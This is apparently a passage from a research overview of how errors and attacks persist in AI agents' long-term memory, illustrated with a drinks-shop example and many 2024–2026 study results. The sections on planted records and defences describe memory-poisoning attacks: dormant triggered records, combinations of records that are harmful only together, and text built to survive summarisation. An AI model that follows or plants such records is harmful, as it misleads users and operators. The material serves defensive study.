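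$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta_t\begin{cases} e\,k_t^{\top} & \text{if } \|e\|\le\delta_t\\[2pt] \delta_t\,\dfrac{e}{\|e\|}\,k_t^{\top} & \text{if } \|e\|>\delta_t\end{cases}$$

Here η_t is the size of the learning step, and the model scales every key to length 1. Suppose the limit δ is 1. An ordinary token with an error of size 1 changes the memory by η. A corrupted token with an error of size 50 would change it by 50η with squared error, but changes it by only η with the limit, in the direction of the token's own error. YAAD itself uses a closely related rule with a two-layer network as its memory. It also drops the carried-over surprise, so one bad token does not keep changing the memory.

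The limit varies because YAAD computes δ from the input. If an unusual input also produces a high δ, the limit protects the memory less when protection matters most. The limit also applies to each token separately, so errors can add up. A damaged file may contain thousands of corrupted tokens, and fifty that push the memory in the same direction can together change it as much as one unlimited error of size 50.

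Behrouz and colleagues set out three questions for their experiments: whether different losses produce different models in practice, how different ways of forgetting affect performance on long texts, and how the new models perform on standard tasks. None of these questions is directly about whether the Huber loss protects the memory from noise. Good scores on ordinary text cannot show that it does, since they could come from other parts of the design. A direct test would be to train two versions of YAAD that differ only in their loss, expose a copy of each to the same noise, and then compare each exposed copy with an unexposed copy of the same version on clean text.

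## From 2024: agents that write their own long-term memory

Many agents keep an external memory of plain-text notes, which people can read, unlike a recurrent state. Clearing the context does not remove these notes, so an error in one can affect a later conversation, possibly with a different person.

### The memory cycle

Such a memory works in five steps:

1. The agent writes down something from the current session that may be useful later.
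2. Software stores the record, often after shortening it or merging it with others.
3. In a later session, a search retrieves the records that best match the new request and adds them to the context.
4. The model uses them to answer or to choose an action.
5. The agent rewrites its memory by saving the result or replacing old records with a summary.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle that also includes deleting records and sharing them with other agents.

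Suppose an agent manages the stock of a drinks shop. In the first session, it uses a tool to check how much lemonade is left. The shop has 12 cases of 24 bottles, but the tool's reply breaks off after the number 12, and the agent takes this to mean 12 bottles.

| Session | What the agent retrieves | What it does | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Misreads the stock level | "12 bottles of lemonade left" |
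| 2 | The note about 12 bottles | Orders 500 bottles, though the shop has 288 | "Lemonade sells out fast. Order 500 a week." |
| 3 | The ordering rule | Rents extra storage | "Lemonade needs extra storage in summer." |

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, write the change in memory from one session to the next as

$$M_{j+1}=F(M_j,\,C_j)$$

Here M_j is the memory at the start of session j, C_j is everything that happens during the session, and F is the procedure that updates the memory. Suppose a second copy of the shop's agent received the complete reply in session 1. The two copies have the same weights, and the tool works normally from then on, but their memories differ, so only the first copy orders too much lemonade. This is state corruption, and it would not be repaired if someone deleted the note about 12 bottles once session 2 was over, because the agent would still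 have the ordering rule.

Memory software also makes mistakes on ordinary input. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for this software, found persistent problems with extracting facts from conversations, updating them and answering questions about them. Some systems fail at updates far more often than others. *MemReader* (2026) reports that, on this benchmark, a system called Zep made 47% of updates correctly and missed 52%, while its own system made 95% correctly.

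Bad records then affect the tasks that use them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added noise to the starting memory of AgentDriver, an agent for self-driving cars. The agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even when its memory did not change after the noise was added.

### Two routes from one error to later answers

The shop's error spread through the agent's notes, but it could also have spread through the manager, who might have asked why the shop was running out of lemonade. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in simulated 15-turn conversations. At turn 3, they replaced the model's answer with a correct or a wrong version, which differed in a single claim. They gave one version to the software that updates the memory and one to a second model that plays the user and asks the next question.

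This produces four versions of each conversation. Let Y be the share of conversations in which the error appears at a given later turn. Its first subscript shows whether the memory software received the correct (c) or erroneous (e) answer, and its second shows the same for the simulated user. Then

$$\text{memory effect}=Y_{ec}-Y_{cc},\qquad \text{question effect}=Y_{ce}-Y_{cc}$$

The version with no error, cc, serves as the copy that was never exposed.

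When the error entered through both the memory and the question, it appeared in the next answer 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version for one small model and 64 points more often for another. Twelve turns after the error, the differences were 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in the memory itself, and direct questions could still bring it out after it had disappeared from ordinary answers. The memory route had the larger and more persistent effect, while the question route mattered mainly when a later question returned to the topic.

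Three turns after the error, the researchers repaired one route or both by restoring the clean version's memory, its conversation, or the two together:

| Repair | Error remaining in answers to direct questions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | – |
| Conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

An operator would not normally have a clean version to restore. Xiao and colleagues tested the repairs on one model with 7 billion weights, and they kept only conversations in which the wrong claim had reached the memory. Each test was a single conversation, so the tests do not show how long such errors last across sessions.

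The error steadily faded from memory when the software rewrote one running summary after every turn, but it remained when the software kept each exchange as a separate record. Rewriting therefore seems to remove errors, though it can also remove or distort correct information.

### How rewriting damages good notes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles it had already solved without any memory. They showed it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its notes after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote notes on all the solutions together, it solved all 19, even after 50 rounds.

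Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved exaggerates the fall in accuracy, because some of those successes were lucky. In ten repeated runs on a broader set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting. Lucky successes also cannot explain why notes written in one pass did no harm.

Another test restricted what the model could do when it updated its notes:

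| How the model updates its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Edits old notes freely | 43.2% |
| Adds notes, and can read the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, but cannot edit them | 64.0% |
| Adds notes without reading the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no notes | 76.6% |

The influence of old notes on new ones seems to matter at least as much as editing, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging step. In their results, banning edits gained 7 points, and then hiding the old notes gained another 20.

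The notes went wrong when the model merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted its notes too closely to the examples it had seen. In a shopping test, one stored routine made the agent more likely to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Removing that routine raised the agent's success rate.

More capable agents had similar trouble when they could manage their memory freely. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, so it still benefited from its memory. Peak scores are partly luck, which explains some of each decline, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished ten points below their scores without memory.

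### Errors that return in new summaries

Deleting a bad note may not remove the error for good. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish two ways an error can persist. In propagation, an agent retrieves a faulty rule and follows it again. In reproduction, it derives a new faulty rule from records of what it did under the old one. If the shop's manager deleted the ordering rule, the order history would still show 500 bottles a week, and an agent summarising that history could conclude that the shop needs that many.

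They compared several kinds of memory using three open models and three sets of simulated tasks: housework, shopping and school science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. These are averages over the nine combinations:

| What the agent keeps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No long-term memory | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
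| Rules, summaries and raw records | 49.3% |
| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Raw records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Raw records beat rules and summaries in seven of the nine combinations. In the last row, the agent can use its raw records to write guidance for the current task, but it discards that guidance afterwards. Storing the guidance lowered success by 3 to 28 points in all four combinations where Wang and colleagues tried it. Every design still did better on average than no memory, so the paper's title overstates the harm.

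These results show that stored rules can hurt performance, but not that reproduction is the reason. To look for evidence that it is, the researchers flagged rules that accompanied lower success and traced their ancestry. In most of the six cases they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 points. However, an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make those rules look harmful. The paper also does not report the group sizes.

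Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues that provides better evidence. Removing harmful skills from an agent's memory recovered little of its lost performance. Also removing everything derived from those skills recovered more, but not all of it.

### Correct records with the wrong status

Raw records preserve detail, but they also preserve facts that are no longer true, so the memory software has to track which records are current. In *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a record's status as current or outdated is wrong but its text is intact. In one of their cases, a user asks for the week's to-do list and the memory contains two current items. The status information for one is missing, so the software passes only the other to the model, and the list comes out incomplete.

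The researchers created 2,080 faults in which the status was missing, out of date, reversed or contradictory. In 96% of them, the fault changed what the model received from memory. They then graded 298 selected cases more carefully, using answers from six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Accuracy on questions about long conversations fell from 70.9% to 30.4%, then recovered to 69.6% when they restored the correct status. On a second dataset, a score that rewards using valid memories and leaving out deleted ones fell from 67.1 to 36.5, then recovered to 62.7.

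Part of this result is built into the design, since a model cannot use a record it never receives. The recovery is also an upper limit, because the researchers already knew the correct status. Still, the test shows that these models could rarely compensate for a status error on their own.

An out-of-date status appeared to do the most harm, lowering scores by 32 to 58 points depending on the model. This ranking relies on a cruder automatic scorer, which agreed with more careful grading on only 60 of 96 answers in one check. The ranking is still plausible, because an outdated record gives the model a specific wrong answer with no sign that anything is missing.

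### Planted records

Attackers can deliberately exploit the memory cycle by planting records. A planted record may do nothing until an agent retrieves it in a later session, unlike the phrases that made Mamba models lose information. In 2024, the AgentPoison attack succeeded at least 80% of the time after corrupting less than 0.1% of the records in a memory, according to Lin and colleagues' survey. AgentPoison required direct access to the stored records, but later attacks needed only ordinary conversation with the agent or a web page it might read.

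Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. One attack in the survey succeeded in 76.6% of the cases in which the agent retrieved the planted record, but in only 35.6% of all cases, including those in which the agent failed to retrieve it.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested 1,227 cases on ten models and three kinds of memory, counting how often the agent's later behavior matched what the attacker wanted:

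| What the attacker plants | No defence | Consistency check before writing | Several defences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record that is harmful by itself | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Several records that are harmful only together | 51.7% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| A record that has no effect until a certain situation arises | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |

Records from tools or other agents caused more corruption than records from users. Removing the planted records from what the agent retrieved made 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers clean again, which shows that the records had caused the corruption.

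An operator might hope that routine memory management would clear planted text out. Yang and colleagues tested this with two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, using text designed to persist:

- When the memory kept only recent text, ordinary planted text soon disappeared. The specially designed text was still there in every one of more than 20 rounds.
- When a search ranked 3,000 stored records by relevance, about 23 of the top 50 were planted, even though the new tasks had nothing to do with them.
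- Summarising helped most. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history, but only 3% to 15% of the time when it condensed that history into lessons.

The second result came after 300 tasks had led the agent to the attacker's page, far more exposure than most agents would have. The third creates a dilemma, because summarising removes most planted text but also damages useful notes.

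### From test agents to products

In most of these studies, researchers inserted the faults, chose tasks that would reveal them, or kept only cases in which the error took hold. Several used small models. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often deployed products fail. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, found no long-term case study of recovery in a production system.

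The mechanisms are more likely than the rates to carry over to products, since any product that saves notes and retrieves them later uses much the same cycle. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven published memory frameworks that developers can build into their own agents, including Mem0, Letta and LangMem. Every one fell from its peak in at least one setting. A product could be safer than a test agent if it saves less, keeps users' records apart or asks before important actions, but it could be less safe if it runs for months and reads many more untrusted pages.

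### Recording where a memory came from

Provenance is a record of a memory's source, its date and the older memories it was derived from. It is the main defence against errors that survive in summaries, because an operator who finds one bad record can trace everything derived from it. In the shop's case, provenance would have linked the ordering rule to the truncated reply about stock. But provenance does not show whether a source was right, so the false note would still have listed a trusted tool as its source.

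Memory software can also use provenance to give records from unreliable sources less weight during retrieval. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this cut attacks that combine several records from 51.7% to 17.0%, but it barely helped against single harmful records (45.4% to 43.7%). Lin and colleagues note that a strong penalty on untrusted sources can also exclude true evidence.

Tracing memories to their sources can also delete too much, especially when each summary covers many turns. LinEra, a system in the survey, makes a memory unreadable if any of its recorded sources is deleted. When each summary covered a whole session, deleting 1% of conversation turns made 73% of the derived memories unreadable and cut a question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8. When each summary covered four turns, the same deletion made 3.8% unreadable and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. That is close to the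 3.9% loss expected by chance, because a memory built from four turns has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁴ of losing at least one.

### Checks before writing

The software can check each new record before saving it, much as a detector checks each input. This works well against records that are harmful by themselves, as the fall from 45.4% to 4.8% shows, but less well against records that become harmful later, because there may be nothing wrong with them when the software checks them.

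When there was no attack, the consistency check lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. A standard perplexity filter lowered it from 94.4% to 61.3% and still let 58.6% of attacks succeed. Accuracy may not reflect the rejection of records that the test questions didn't need. A consistency check could reject a true update because it contradicts an outdated record.

Checks can also catch accidental errors. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new skill before a shopping agent saved it, which raised the agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the approved skills to the agent that normally writes guidance for each task and then discards it, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so approved skills can still be worse than guidance written for the task.

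### Separating data from instructions

Some planted text works by giving the agent orders. Lin and colleagues describe several systems, including CaMeL, that separate the agent's instructions from the data it reads and limit how far untrusted text can influence its use of tools. In such a system, a note from a web page could supply a price but not make the agent send an email.

Part of the evidence for these designs is a computer-checked proof of the integrity of actions in the single-user core of PerMIT, which requires confirmation of exact values before a tool uses them. A related design, TMA-NM, depends on the software correctly labelling the origin of each record. Gao and colleagues did not include such a system in their comparison, so there is no comparable success rate for their three kinds of planted memory against these designs.

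Separating data from instructions would not have protected the shop, because "12 bottles" is data, and a false number can cause a bad order without containing any instruction. Separation would also limit the agent's use of some helpful memories, mainly procedures learned from outside, such as a good repair guide on a website, which it could not follow until someone approved them.

### Expiry

Memory software can give records a fixed lifetime or mark them invalid when something replaces them. Both methods are meant to deal with outdated facts, but a fixed lifetime also deletes facts that are still true, such as a customer's allergy. Keeping the records an agent uses often is no safer, because a bad record that is retrieved frequently would survive while a good one that is rarely needed would be deleted. Rewriting a record can also give its contents a new expiry date. The shop's ordering rule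 would outlast the note it was based on unless it inherited the note's expiry date.

*When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a study of five memory systems, none of which enforced the withdrawal of records in every case. Two could return a withdrawn record together with its replacement, one only after researchers overrode its default filter. When they did, both ranked the withdrawn record first.

Deleting notes can improve an agent's memory when the agent chooses well what to delete. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle test, letting the model delete notes as well as add them raised its score from 50.0% to 64.0%.

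### Rollback

The defences so far try to keep bad records out or limit their influence. Rollback repairs the memory after the agent has used a bad record. The simplest version restores a saved copy of the whole memory, which loses every good record added since. It can also bring back information a user has asked the operator to delete.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a more selective repair on 150 simulated cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Their method deletes the bad records, traces which later steps depended on them, keeps steps with independent support, and repeats only those needed for a new answer. To see whether a repair lasted, they asked the same question again in a fresh session. The third column below combines their two measures to give the share of all cases that stayed correct:

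| Repair | Answer corrected | Still correct when asked again | Good memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole memory | 40.7% | 32.7% | 0% |
| Delete every record the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 19.3% | 78.9% |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Selective rollback | 85.3% | 62.7% | 100% |
| Same deletions, but repeat nearly every step | 84.0% | 78.0% | 100% |

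Selective rollback corrected the most answers at first, but 26.6% of the failures it fixed returned, compared with 12.1% when a language model planned the repair. Failures caused by outdated records came back 78% of the time. Repeating nearly every step gave the most lasting results but took 24 model calls per case, compared with about six for selective rollback.

All the methods also received a list of the faulty records, which an operator would first have to find. The test provides little evidence about removing memories derived from those records, because nearly all of them passed a lenient check for independent support, and the selective method removed none of them.

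After-DeleteBench, another test in Lin and colleagues' survey, compares an agent after a cleanup with one that never received the deleted information. It checks whether the cleaned agent can still reconstruct any of that information, save it again or recall it in a later session.

Repairing the memory does not undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. Restoring the shop's notes would prevent the next oversized order, but someone would still have to return the 500 bottles and cancel the storage.
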